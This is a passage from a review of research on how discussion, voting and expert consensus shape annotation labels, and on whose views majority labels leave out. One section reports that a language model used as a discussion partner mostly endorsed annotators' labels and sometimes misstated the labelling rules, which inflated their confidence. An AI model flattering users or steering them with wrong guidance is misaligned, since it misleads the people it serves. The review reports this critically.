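Even an exact tie between panels that adopted the majority's label and panels that didn't wouldn't show that dissenters had any influence, because the second group includes panels that never agreed. If 68 panels had sided with the majority and the other 68 had stayed divided, the result would have been a tie even though no dissenter had persuaded anyone. The analysis also left out panels whose dissenter had dropped out of the study.

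The bonus may have encouraged conformity. Workers could earn an extra $0.50 for each disputed item if the whole panel chose the answer an expert would give. Few items had an expert answer, so the researchers eventually paid every panel that agreed on one of the two main labels. Workers may not have known this in advance, but the promised bonus also required a unanimous answer, so a lone holdout cost the other two money. A shared prize also increased conformity in Deutsch and Gerard's line experiment. The private final answers and the "irresolvable" option probably reduced this pressure, but the study had no comparison group without them.

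A better test would use only items with known answers and compare how often panels adopt the majority's label when the majority is right and when it is wrong. A panel that weighs reasons well should adopt a correct majority label nearly every time and reject a wrong one fairly often. The researchers published their data, so others could run this test, although the data include only 25 sentences with known answers.

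### A language model as discussion partner

Live discussion requires several people to be online at once, and a fifth of the workers in Schaekermann and colleagues' study dropped out before the end. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) tried replacing the other panel members with a language model. They instructed Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to act as a Socratic questioner that asks annotators for their evidence, points out gaps in their reasoning and avoids using outside knowledge.

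Each of 133 people labelled one review and one sentence from the 2018 experiment, discussed each label with the model, and then labelled both again. The researchers compared the results with their own reanalysis of the 2018 data:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | "Very sure" before | "Very sure" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion with a language model | 53.5% | 64.8% | 57.5% | 85.3% |
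| Reanalysed 2018 data | 47.2% | 48.9% | 65.7% | 66.4% |

The accuracy figures cover the 21 sentences with known answers that both studies could use, while the confidence figures cover both tasks. For the language model, accuracy is based on just 71 labels, so the improvement is a net gain of eight correct answers.

The comparison makes human discussion look worse than it probably was. The 2018 figures include labels on which workers hadn't disagreed enough to need a discussion, and these labels were unlikely to change. If panels had discussed one label in five and raised accuracy on those by 8.5 points, overall accuracy would have risen by only the 1.7 points shown in the table. Schaekermann and colleagues found a significant benefit from discussion in their analysis. The two studies also recruited people from different platforms, seven years apart.

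Khadar and colleagues had no comparison group that reconsidered its labels without the model, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering alone. Some may also have come from having to explain an answer. In the MicroTalk experiment, people who wrote a justification did better before they had read any reply.

The model also influenced which way people changed their labels. About three-quarters of the people who switched between the two labels on a sentence moved from "expressed" to "not expressed". In some chats the model wrongly wrote that a sentence had to state the relation outright, when an implied relation could also count. In one chat it wrote that "not expressed" was the more accurate label. A discussion partner that pushes everyone towards one answer will improve accuracy whenever that answer is right, even if nobody's reasoning has improved.

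Confidence rose much more than accuracy did. After the discussion, people were very sure of 85% of their labels, yet 35% of the labels that the researchers could check were still wrong. A likely reason is that the chatbot's most common type of message endorsed the person's label, which some participants said made them feel "validated". One participant was more confident because the chatbot had understood their reasoning, which suggested that other people would too. Others called it an "echo chamber" or said they could "steam roll" it.

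An annotator who has talked to an agreeable partner may report high confidence in an answer that nobody has seriously challenged. This is a problem for any project that uses annotators' confidence to decide which labels to trust. In the 2018 panels, which always included someone who disagreed, the share of answers that annotators were very sure of was almost the same after discussion as before.

On the sarcasm reviews, 6% of people who talked to the model changed their label, compared with 11% in the 2018 data. The difference could be due to chance. Those reviews have no correct answer, so neither rate is better.

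### Discussion among medical experts

Medical researchers often treat a consensus among specialists as the best available answer. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared such a consensus with a majority vote. Three retina specialists separately graded eye photographs for damage from diabetes, on a five-point scale from none to the most advanced stage. They then discussed every image they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

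Discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 of the 1,813 images clear enough to grade, raising 97 and lowering 16. In the final consensus, 210 images showed moderate or worse disease. The majority vote had identified 88.1% of these and missed 25, while the specialists working alone had each identified 74% to 82%.

These figures are weaker evidence for discussion than they appear, because accuracy was measured against the consensus that discussion produced. The consensus scores 100% by definition, and the vote loses points whenever the specialists changed their minds, whether or not they were right to. The changes were mostly upward, perhaps because some specialists pointed out damage that the others had missed, or perhaps because discussion pushed severity ratings up, as it did with the dollar awards in mock juries.

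Some evidence favours the first reading. A specialist later reviewed 193 images on which the consensus differed from the majority vote of three other eye doctors. The most common cause, in 69 cases, was that the doctors had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina. In another 39, the two groups disagreed about whether a mark was real or an artifact, such as a dust spot on the camera lens. A dissenter can prove mistakes like these by pointing to the bulge or the dust spot.

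Results from Krause and colleagues' image-reading software give some further evidence that discussion can make labels more accurate. When they gave the software more detailed images, its measured performance at detecting mild or worse disease improved clearly against the consensus, but hardly at all against the majority vote. This would make sense if graders had found real small lesions through discussion. The evidence isn't fully independent, because the researchers had used consensus grades on other images to adjust the software.

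The specialists found that the official definitions didn't clearly separate moderate from severe disease in every case, so they worked out more precise ones as they went along. Their consensus was therefore partly a convention, and another panel might have drawn the line elsewhere. Krause and colleagues suggest comparing different panels, which would show how much of a consensus depends on who is on the panel.

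Discussing only the disputed images also leaves shared mistakes in place, and some projects check even less. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a study of a national screening programme, an image could keep its grade without specialist review if the software and a local grader agreed on it. If both missed the same bulge, the reference label would be wrong and both would be scored as correct.

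An expert consensus is hard to interpret without an outside check, as a small study of sleep recordings shows. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three certified sleep technologists label the sleep stage in each of 1,920 half-minute recordings. At least one of them disagreed with the others on 29%. The technologists then met to discuss 30 of these cases, with no time limit and the option of declaring a case irresolvable, and agreed unanimously on all 30.

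On those 30 cases, two of the technologists' original answers agreed with the final ones with kappas of 0.63 and 0.50. The third technologist's kappa was 0.02, about what chance would produce. Across the full set of recordings, though, the third technologist had agreed with the other two about as well as they had agreed with each other. The third technologist may have been wrong about the hardest cases, and the others could show why, or may have given way more easily. Nobody knows the true sleep stages, so we can't tell from the labels which explanation is right.

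In Schaekermann and colleagues' study, expert discussion produced different labels from a majority vote. They took some confidence in discussion from this, but it shows only that discussion changed the labels, not that it made them more accurate. Their recordings of the meetings are more useful because they show why the technologists disagreed. Often, the technologists had set their screens to different scales, which made the same signal look different. They could fix this by comparing settings. They also often disagreed when a single half-minute of sleep data contained more than one stage of sleep, and they had to decide which one to count.

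### Averaging the answers of several groups

The largest study with checkable answers, *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), tested 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires rather than annotators. The audience first wrote down answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

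The researchers had complete data from 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 initial answers. Discussion accounted for most of this improvement, since averages of people's second answers improved by less than 3% on the questions that nobody had discussed.

But the answers from one or two five-person groups were no better than the average of their members' first guesses. The advantage appeared only with three or more groups. This matters for annotation because most projects that use discussion have one panel per item.

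The reason is that discussion had two effects. It brought group answers closer to the truth on average, which reduced bias. It also made members of the same group more alike and different groups less alike, because each group settled on its own answer. If the groups are independent, the expected squared error of an average of m group answers is:

bias² + variance / m

Here the variance measures how much the answers differ from one group to another. Suppose simple averages of five people have a bias of 10 and a variance of 25, while discussed answers have a bias of 6 and a variance of 81. With one group, the expected squared error is 125 for simple averages and 117 for discussed answers, so discussion hardly helps. Averaging the answers of four groups lowers these errors to about 106 and 56. Averaging reduces the error from differences between groups but not the bias they all share, so the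 method with less bias is more accurate once there are enough groups.

Averages of the private answers people gave after the discussion were even more accurate overall than averages of the group answers, though this varied by question. Taking the private answers from different groups also helped. The average of five, each from a separate group, was more accurate than the average of every initial answer in the auditorium. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites this experiment to support using panels of only three or four judges.

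A labelling project could copy the method by giving an important item to several panels that don't talk to each other, then collecting everyone's final label in private. With 15 annotators, it could run five panels of three. Safety labels usually can't be averaged like heights, so the project would have to count votes or store the distribution of labels, and Navajas and colleagues didn't test either. If four panels said "safe" and one said "harmful", the project would also learn that another group could have discussed the same item and reached the opposite label, which a single panel's consensus can't show.

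## What does discussion do to labels that have no agreed correct answer?

Researchers could check whether discussion improved people's guesses of the Eiffel Tower's height because the height is known. A rating of how offensive a joke is has no agreed correct answer to check it against, so researchers who study such labels have to measure something other than accuracy.

Suppose five annotators separately rate how offensive a joke is on a scale from 1 to 7 and choose 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. They discuss it, rate it again in private and choose 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. The gap between the highest and lowest ratings has shrunk from six points to two, and the average has risen from 4 to 5. A researcher could have a second panel discuss the same joke to see whether its average also ends up near 5, and could ask the annotator who first chose 1 whether 5 is a fair result.

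The researcher would then know how spread out the ratings are, which way they moved, whether another panel gives the same ratings and whether people accept them. None of this shows that 5 is a better rating than 4, because people can readily agree on an answer even when the question has no settled one, as they did in the 2018 sarcasm panels.

Annotators may also converge just because they looked at the joke twice. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports this effect, though in language models rather than human annotators. The models were unanimous on 43.2% of 280 items at first, and on 83.6% after each took a second careful look without seeing any other model's answer. That gain was about four-fifths of the increase that a full round of debate produced.

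### Separating doubt from disagreement

A single rating doesn't show how sure the annotator was. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, asked annotators for a range instead. To rate how toxic a comment is, an annotator sets the lowest and highest ratings that seem acceptable, using example comments already placed on the scale as a guide. A wide range means the annotator is unsure. If two annotators give narrow ranges in different places on the scale, both are sure and they disagree.

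Chen and Zhang turn these ranges into two scores for each item. Ambiguity is the average width of the ranges. Disagreement depends on how much the ranges overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, annotator i's agreement with annotator j is:

(length of the overlap / width of i's range) − width of j's range

The second term corrects for chance, because a wide range will overlap with most others wherever it lies. Chen and Zhang add up each annotator's agreement with the others, average the totals and reverse the sign, so that a higher score means more disagreement. For two annotators, the formulas give these results:

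| Ranges | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.4–0.6 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Both 0.1–0.9 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.1–0.3 and 0.6–0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0–0.05 and 0.95–1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The two annotators in the last pair are certain of opposite answers, yet they score lower on disagreement than the pair above them, because the formula ignores the distance between ranges that don't overlap. So a drop in the score doesn't always mean that opinions have moved closer together.

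The two scores determine what happens to an item next:

1. Annotators give their ranges separately, and the project calculates both scores.
2. If ambiguity is high, the project adds context, such as the earlier comment that a possibly toxic comment was answering.
3. If disagreement is high, a separate group of workers rates the item. Two or three of them then chat about their ranges and write a guideline to prevent similar disagreements.
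4. The project adds the context to the item or the guideline to the instructions, and annotators rate the items again. It can repeat the process if too much uncertainty remains.

Chen and Zhang tested this on 50 word pairs, which annotators rated for similarity, and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which they rated for toxicity. Five annotators rated each item, and each version of the task used new annotators. Forty other workers held the discussions, and each was paid for an hour that included ten discussions. After removing duplicates, Chen and Zhang had six new guidelines for word similarity and five for toxicity.

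### Better understanding or a narrower rule

The guidelines reduced disagreement on the most disputed tenth of items by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Adding context reduced ambiguity on the most ambiguous tenth by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments.

A tenth of 50 is only five items. Because the researchers picked the five with the most extreme scores, new annotators would probably have disagreed less about them even without guidelines. The context condition partly checks for this, because new annotators rated the same items there and their disagreement did not fall significantly.

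Across all 50 items, the guidelines had no significant effect, and average disagreement and ambiguity both rose slightly. Chen and Zhang think the guidelines were too narrow or too vague to work well on other items. One guideline was that words in a "natural progression" are more similar, but annotators could still disagree about what counts as one.

The people who discussed the items didn't produce the final ratings, so the experiment measured the effect of giving annotators new rules and can't show whether anyone was persuaded. Disagreement may have fallen partly because the rules excluded some reasonable ratings. According to one guideline, "Antonyms (light/dark, good/evil) are similar." Without it, an annotator could rate "light" and "dark" as dissimilar because they are opposites, or as similar because both describe brightness.

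When discussion produces a rule that reduces disagreement, the opposite rule might have reduced it just as well. Chen and Zhang told the discussants that there was "no single correct answer" and gave the example of comparing the sizes of circular objects, where a guideline could validly tell annotators to measure only the circle or the whole object.

For safety labels, the choice of rule matters more. Under one toxicity guideline, comments about policies, as opposed to people, were not toxic. An annotator might think it toxic to demand that a religious minority lose the right to vote, but would have to rate the demand as not toxic because it concerns a policy. The disagreement score would fall, and the new ratings would not show the annotator's own view.

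In Röttger and colleagues' terms, the discussion has turned a descriptive task into a prescriptive one. The people running a project may want that, but then they need a reason to let a few crowd workers choose the rule.

There is also some evidence that guidelines improve annotators' understanding. On the most disputed word pairs, annotators who read the guidelines disagreed less but gave significantly wider ranges. Chen and Zhang suspect that the guidelines made annotators consider meanings and relationships they would otherwise have missed. If the guidelines had only ruled out readings, the ranges should have narrowed. Chen and Zhang did not find the same increase for toxicity.

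More uncertainty can be an improvement. Annotators found the pair "bank" and "money" more ambiguous when they saw an example sentence about the bank of a river. They had presumably been more certain before because they overlooked that meaning.

A project team could test the two explanations by writing a second guideline that settles the dispute the other way and randomly assigning each annotator one of the two. If both guidelines reduce disagreement equally, the drop mostly shows that annotators follow instructions. The team could also ask annotators privately whether they think their guideline is right.

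Discussion can change the answer options as well as the rules. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi (2025) studied anti-autistic language by having annotators label sentences alone and then meet to relabel sentences together. They also simplified the labelling scheme during the meeting. People agree more often by chance when they have fewer options, so agreement under the old and new schemes isn't directly comparable. To compare schemes with different numbers of options, Rizvi converted every label to "ableist" or "not ableist".

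### Scoring streets alone and as a group

In the Judgment Sieve experiment, one set of people talked and another set rated, but a project in Montréal recorded what the same people decided before and after talking. For *Street Review*, Mushkani and Koseki (2025) interviewed 28 residents, many from marginalised groups, to map how inclusive residents found the city's streets. Twelve of them joined three discussion groups.

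Each resident first scored photographs of 20 streets from 1 to 4 for accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. The group then discussed the reasons for these scores and agreed on a shared score for each image. The sessions lasted about three hours. If the groups scored all 120 images that Mushkani and Koseki describe, they had at most 90 seconds per image for all three steps. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a thesis that covers the same project, gives the number of images as 20, which would allow up to nine minutes each.

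*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) reports that the group scores were not simple averages of the individual ones. In several cases, the discussion led people to reinterpret a criterion, notice different details or revise an earlier score. This is evidence that discussion did more than combine existing opinions, but a group can depart from its average without anyone learning anything. For example, four people who start with scores of 3, 3, 3 and 1 may settle on 3 just by following the majority. If they settle on 1 because the fourth person pointed out a step that a wheelchair couldn't get over, the other three have learned something that changed their scores.

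The groups' scores also agreed with each other more than the individuals' scores did on all four criteria. The thesis measures this agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between streets rather than differences between raters.

Some of that increase would probably have happened without any discussion, because combining several people's scores cancels out some of their individual quirks. If single raters have an intraclass correlation of r, the average of k raters has one of:

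k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.3, the average of four people's scores has a reliability of 1.2 / 1.9, or about 0.63, even if they never meet. To isolate the effect of talking, researchers would have to compare each group's agreed scores with the averages of its members' earlier scores. With only three groups, that comparison would be imprecise.

Residents agreed more about aesthetics than about inclusivity, both before and after discussion. Poor photographs explained some of the disagreement, but residents still disagreed about inclusivity when the images were clear. That makes it more likely that they had different views of what makes a street welcoming. Mushkani recommends recording any disagreement that remains after discussion and using it to decide which criteria a city can reasonably reduce to a single score.

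People may also have no preference to discuss. In a separate test, residents compared pairs of AI-generated images of public spaces, one from an original image model and one from a version trained on local preferences. Out of 2,100 comparisons, they preferred the trained version in 700 and the original in 300, and answered "neutral" in the other 1,100. The trained version won 70% of the comparisons with a winner, but only a third of the total. If the residents had been required to discuss each pair until they chose one image, the data would contain a winner for every pair, including many where they had no preference.

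### Consistency between cases and between panels

If a consensus label reflects a settled view, people should reach a similar label when they see a similar item. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) tested this in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* by bringing the same online jury back together for a similar case. They changed the names jurors saw on screen, so the jurors didn't realise they had already deliberated together.

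Juries were as consistent as individuals, although the researchers had expected chance events early in a conversation to push similar cases towards different verdicts. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that the experiment had 1,403 participants and that groups that deliberated were consistent about 63% of the time, compared with about 46% when the researchers pooled the opinions of people who had not talked to each other.

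A simple model shows how a majority vote can be less consistent than the individual voters, and how discussion can make it more consistent. Suppose five jurors split three to two, and each has an 80% chance of giving the same answer in a similar case. A vote on the second case would have the same result only 65% of the time, because one juror's change of mind can be enough to reverse it. If discussion of the first case won over the two dissenters, and all five started the second case with the same opinion, at least three would have to change their minds to reverse the result, so it would stay the same 94% of the time.

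Hu and colleagues found something like this in their juries, which were consistent partly because of group polarization, as discussion hardened the opinions most jurors already held. A jury can therefore be consistent by repeating the view most of its members started with, whether or not that view was well reasoned.

Annotation projects usually need a different kind of consistency, in which separate panels give the same item the same label. The experiment with reconvened juries didn't test this, and the process that makes one jury consistent could make separate panels differ. If 60% of annotators consider a comment harmful, and each panel of five talks until everyone accepts its initial majority's view, about 68% of panels would label the comment harmful and 32% harmless.

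Every panel would be unanimous, but if about 68% of panels chose one label and 32% chose the other, two panels would give the same label only 57% of the time (0.68² + 0.32²). Two annotators working alone would agree 52% of the time.

### Whether people accept the result

When a question has no correct answer, people may still accept a decision because they think the process was fair. *Digital Juries* (Fan and Zhang, 2020) applied this idea to social media, proposing that a platform choose a jury of its users to discuss a disputed post and agree on what to do about it. People who tried the system thought it was more just than existing moderation, but they disagreed about whether the platform should have to follow a jury's decision or treat it as advice.

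In *Examining the Impact of Digital Jury Moderation*, Micek and Solovey (2024) built a working digital jury system for political posts. Both liberal and conservative jurors thought that the process was fair, that individual jurors' voices were valued and that the outcomes were satisfactory. Conservatives were less likely than liberals to see the process as a legitimate use of the platform's power. Other participants spent two weeks reading posts moderated either by a jury or by Reddit's usual moderators, and their opinions of the content did not differ significantly between the two.

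The jurors' approval may come from having taken part. Readers and people whose posts a jury removes don't take part, so a platform would need to ask them separately whether they approve. People may also approve of a user jury without approving of discussion. The Chinese platforms Douyin and Sina Weibo already use juries of users, but the jurors vote blind, according to *Digital Jurors* (2025), which draws on interviews with 15 of them.

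Average fairness ratings can also hide dissatisfaction among people who were outvoted. Outvoted jurors in Arizona rated their deliberations lower than the majority did, and an annotation project could make the same comparison by asking each panel member for a private final label and a fairness rating. The annotator who first rated the joke 1 might still rate it 1 in private but think the panel reached its 5 fairly. Another might write down 5 to match the panel and resent how the discussion went. If the project looked only at the spread of the final ratings, it would mistake the second annotator for the one who had been convinced.

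## Whose judgments disappear from the final label?

Losing one vote or argument matters little if the annotator could easily win the next. It matters more when the same people lose every time, because the finished dataset then leaves out their view. Most of the evidence on who these people are concerns voting. Researchers took datasets in which several people had labelled each item separately, worked out the majority label and checked who disagreed with it. Their results show whom a vote overrules, but we can only infer that a discussion would overrule the same people.

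### How well the majority label fits each annotator

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, re-examined three datasets covering eight labelling tasks. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely each annotator's labels agreed with the majority labels on the same items. The kappas would be similar if the majority labels represented everyone about equally well. They mostly were for joy, but for disgust, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. About a third of the 1,481 people who had marked texts as positive or negative also agreed very little with the majority. These figures slightly overstate agreement, because each annotator's own vote helped decide the majority label.

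The positive-or-negative dataset also recorded the annotators' race, gender and politics. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label, compared with 0.37 for Black annotators. This gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the differences within each group, so many Black annotators matched the majority better than the typical white annotator did. The result for race (p = 0.02) is also statistically fragile. It was one of three tests, and the usual correction for multiple tests would leave it just short of significance. The test also used 2,390 data points, more than the dataset has annotators, so it may have counted some people more than once. Gender and politics made no significant difference. The study is good evidence that a majority label fits some annotators much better than others, but weaker evidence that race explains which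 ones.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) kept the safety ratings of 104 people in the United States who had each judged the same 350 chatbot conversations. The majority verdict differed from a trust and safety expert's label on 34% of the conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the expert had chosen "unsafe" and the majority "safe", while the reverse happened on only 4%.

When the crowd's vote overrode the expert, it nearly always removed a warning. The crowd missed a problem in about 105 conversations if the labels should reflect how the company would apply its policy, but overriding the expert lost nothing if they should reflect what the public thinks.

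### People whom a text targets

The people a hostile post is about can easily be outvoted on its label, because they may be a small part of the annotator pool. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, studied this problem in a dataset where five people had rated how offensive each text was. If 10% of a pool belongs to the targeted group and a project picks panels of five at random, 59% of panels will have no member of the group and fewer than 1% will have a majority from it.

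Fleisig and colleagues tested whether annotators' differences followed a pattern by training a model to predict each person's rating on a scale from 0 to 4. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.88 points when it had only the text, and by 0.69 points, or 22% less, when it also had the annotator's demographic details and survey answers about life online. Predictions of how the targeted group as a whole would rate a text improved by the same percentage. Knowing more about the annotator wouldn't have helped if the differences had come from careless clicking.

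The survey answers, including whether the person had ever been a target of toxic content, helped predict disagreement about as much as the demographic details did. But predicting disagreement doesn't show how many labels would change if the targeted group made the decision.

For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 annotators in the United States to rate 6,822 social media posts for toxicity, most of them with machine-written replies added for context. Each post was about one of eight groups, including Muslims, Asian people and women. Three members of the group and three non-members rated each post, and members and non-members reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the posts. One disputed post told women not to wear a hijab because it is "a symbol of oppression". An ordinary panel of three might include at most one Muslim annotator, so the non-Muslim majority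 would decide whether that post counts as toxic.

Outvoting the targeted group can make labels too strict as well as too lenient. Non-members were more likely than members to see harm in posts about women, Black people, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. A filter trained on non-members' labels could therefore delete posts that these groups find harmless, including jokes by their members. For posts about Asian people, non-members more often missed harm that members saw.

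Group membership doesn't explain all of the 27.5%, because two panels drawn from the same population would sometimes disagree too. Suppose every annotator, whatever their background, has a 30% chance of calling a borderline post toxic. A majority of three would then call it toxic 21.6% of the time, and two such panels would disagree 34% of the time. Many of these posts were probably borderline, since agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.30 to 0.47, depending on the group). The two sides' ratings differed significantly, so membership had some effect. Comparing two panels of members with each other would show how large that effect was.

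Suvarna and colleagues also trained the same language model on different versions of the labels and tested it against the verdicts of members of the targeted group on 669 posts. It matched those verdicts on 75.2% of posts after training on members' labels, 74.9% after training on the majority vote of all six annotators, and 72.3% after training on non-members' labels. The first two results differ by about two posts, so using the majority vote reduced accuracy very little. But half of the annotators belonged to the targeted group, which is rare on an ordinary panel.

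### Disagreement inside a group

Recruiting members of a group doesn't produce a single group view. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied slurs that some of the people they target have reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship. They chose 100 posts for each of three slurs, used against Black people, gay people and women, and asked 21 members of those communities to label the posts. One question was whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech, assuming its author belonged to the group the slur targets.

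On that question, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for the three slurs, and it didn't exceed 0.33 on any question. In interviews, annotators connected their judgments to their own histories with the word, which differed even among people with the same identity.

The researchers recruited a small sample through professional networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, so the study can't show how divided these communities are as a whole. They gave the annotators no training, and several found it hard to tell the different kinds of reclaimed use apart, so some of the disagreement may come from confusion over the questions. Still, the results show why adding one Black annotator to a panel wouldn't give a project "the Black view" of a post, since a second Black annotator might well give the opposite answer.

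Which group of raters is most united can depend on the statistic. In DICES, Latine raters agreed with each other most on a chance-corrected measure, while white raters most often chose their group's most popular answer.

### People who know something the others don't

An annotator can also be outvoted because they are the only one who understood the text. Some of the posts that Chance and colleagues collected contained a slur for gay men that is also British and Australian slang for a cigarette. Another post paraphrased a song by the American rapper Noname. In another, the writer wanted "a lemonade moment", which one reader took as a reference to Beyoncé and another thought was nonsense.

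Suppose a British annotator and two Americans label a post that uses British slang for a cigarette. The Americans know the word only as a homophobic slur, so they mark the post as hate speech and outvote the British annotator, who read it correctly. Belonging to the targeted group matters little in cases like this, since a straight British annotator would know the slang as well as a gay one.

The loss of a lone annotator's informed judgment is the hardest to count, because a researcher looking at the file later can't tell whether that annotator knew something the others didn't or clicked the wrong button.

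### People who draw the line elsewhere

Annotators who understand a post the same way can still disagree about how bad it must be to warrant a label. One post in a sexism dataset called women "beautiful like flowers" and deserving of "tender loving care". An annotator with a low threshold for sexism might object that the compliment treats women as fragile, while one with a high threshold might see only kindness. The final label leaves out the judgments of annotators whose threshold is less common on the panel.

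Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for such differences in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. On 405 (42.6%) of the 950 disputed posts in the test portion, the workers split between "hate speech" and "offensive" and nobody chose "normal", so they agreed that something was wrong but disagreed about how serious it was.

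The workers had also highlighted the words they based their decisions on. For each pair of workers who had chosen different labels, Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. The result was above one half for 58.2% of pairs, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that the workers had noticed the same thing and judged it differently.

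Overlap in what workers highlighted doesn't rule out carelessness. A worker in a hurry would probably highlight the slur too, then choose between "hateful" and "offensive" without much thought. The highlights of workers who gave the same label didn't overlap significantly more or less than those of workers who gave different labels. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three labels per post are too few to separate a real difference in threshold from noise.

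Recruiting by race and gender may not capture the range of thresholds either. In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) surveyed 170 annotators and found that judgments of hate speech also varied with age and personality. Their survey used only two posts, one hateful and one neutral, so it provides little evidence of how large these differences are across a whole dataset.

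### People who find neither option better

Preference labels can also lose the judgment that neither response is better. If the form offers only "A is better" and "B is better", an annotator who sees no difference has to pick one, and the file records that choice as a preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that one annotator in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, rated the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the exchange, a user had written "Hello", and the chatbot had offered a friendly greeting and asked how it could help. That annotator's choice between this greeting and a similar one would mean almost nothing. The Montréal residents who compared images of public spaces often had no preference either.

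An "unsure" button helps only if the project keeps the answer. DICES raters had one, and they chose "unsure" as their overall verdict in about 6% of cases. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models imitate people's answers, reproduces a conversation from the larger DICES dataset. After a person says they are fine, the chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." A rater could reasonably be unsure whether that reply is safe. But a majority vote will record "safe" or "unsafe" unless most of the panel is also unsure.

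### Is a lone dissent a view or a mistake?

Some outvoted labels are wrong, so a project that kept them all would add many errors to its dataset. Two studies examined how much of the dissent is worth keeping, and their results seem to conflict.

Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, drew 100 disputed posts at random from each of two sexism datasets. An expert decided whether the minority's label was "valid", meaning that someone could explain and justify it, or noise. The expert judged 69% of the disagreements valid in one dataset and 76% in the other. The language model GPT-3.5 did the same task and agreed with the expert about 87% of the time.

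The expert never learned what the annotator was thinking, so a label the expert could justify may still have been an accident. GPT-3.5's answers add little evidence. The researchers asked it whether the minority label was valid and, if so, why, but language models can produce a plausible reason for most labels. They didn't ask it the same question about the majority's labels, so there is nothing to compare the result with.

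In the second dataset, most of the "valid" dissent also arose because the form allowed only one answer. For example, a joke that a woman who drove into a garage door was "quite good at stunt work" was both an insult and a backhanded compliment. The majority chose one category and the minority chose the other, though neither group necessarily objected to the other's reading. Letting annotators choose two categories would have kept both readings.

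Pandya and colleagues also found that five subtle or less common categories of sexism, such as condescending advice, made up 26% of minority labels but only 11% of majority labels. They took this as a sign that minority annotators notice what others overlook. That may be true, but careless clicking would have a similar effect, because annotators who click at random pick rare categories more often than a careful majority does.

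Ghafouri and colleagues were more suspicious of dissent. They used data from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which English-speaking annotators in the United States rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts compared with using everyone, while using only the less consistent half changed it on 11.

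Some of those flips would probably have happened with any smaller pool, because removing people at random also tips close votes. The researchers didn't report a comparison with a random half, so it isn't clear how many of the 17 flips came from removing inconsistency.

Their measure of inconsistency is open to question as well. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, relative to that person's ratings of randomly chosen prompts. Because this compares ratings of different prompts rather than repeated ratings of the same one, someone who carefully separates safe questions about privacy from dangerous ones may look inconsistent, while someone who rates them all as very harmful will look perfectly consistent.

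The less consistent annotators also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale, so removing them removes many people with a high threshold for calling a prompt harmful, whether or not their ratings were noise. Annotators' demographics and personality traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a project couldn't easily tell in advance whose ratings to distrust.

Neither study shows how much dissent is real. Pandya and colleagues tested whether someone could defend a label, and Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether a person's ratings followed a pattern. An annotator could pass either test without believing the label is right, or fail it despite believing that it is.

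Repeating items is a more direct check. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5–8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 others in between. Large changes in an annotator's labels would be a warning sign. In PluriHarms, one annotator gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and zero to a reworded version of the same request. A lone dissent from that person on a similar prompt would be weak evidence. But an annotator can pass the check without having a considered view, for example by misunderstanding the instructions both times. Asking for a reason would help catch that, as would checking whether others with similar knowledge or experience give the same label.

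Agreement with the majority is easier to calculate but can't replace these checks. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warns that identifying people who often disagree with the majority makes their views more likely to be excluded. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, adds that agreement statistics improve when a project drops such people.

For DICES, Aroyo and colleagues used other signs of poor work to remove 19 of the original 123 raters, including people who had worked suspiciously fast and people who had given every conversation the same label. A sincere dissenter who takes time over each answer would pass both checks. Even so, Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from error.

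### What discussion might rescue or silence

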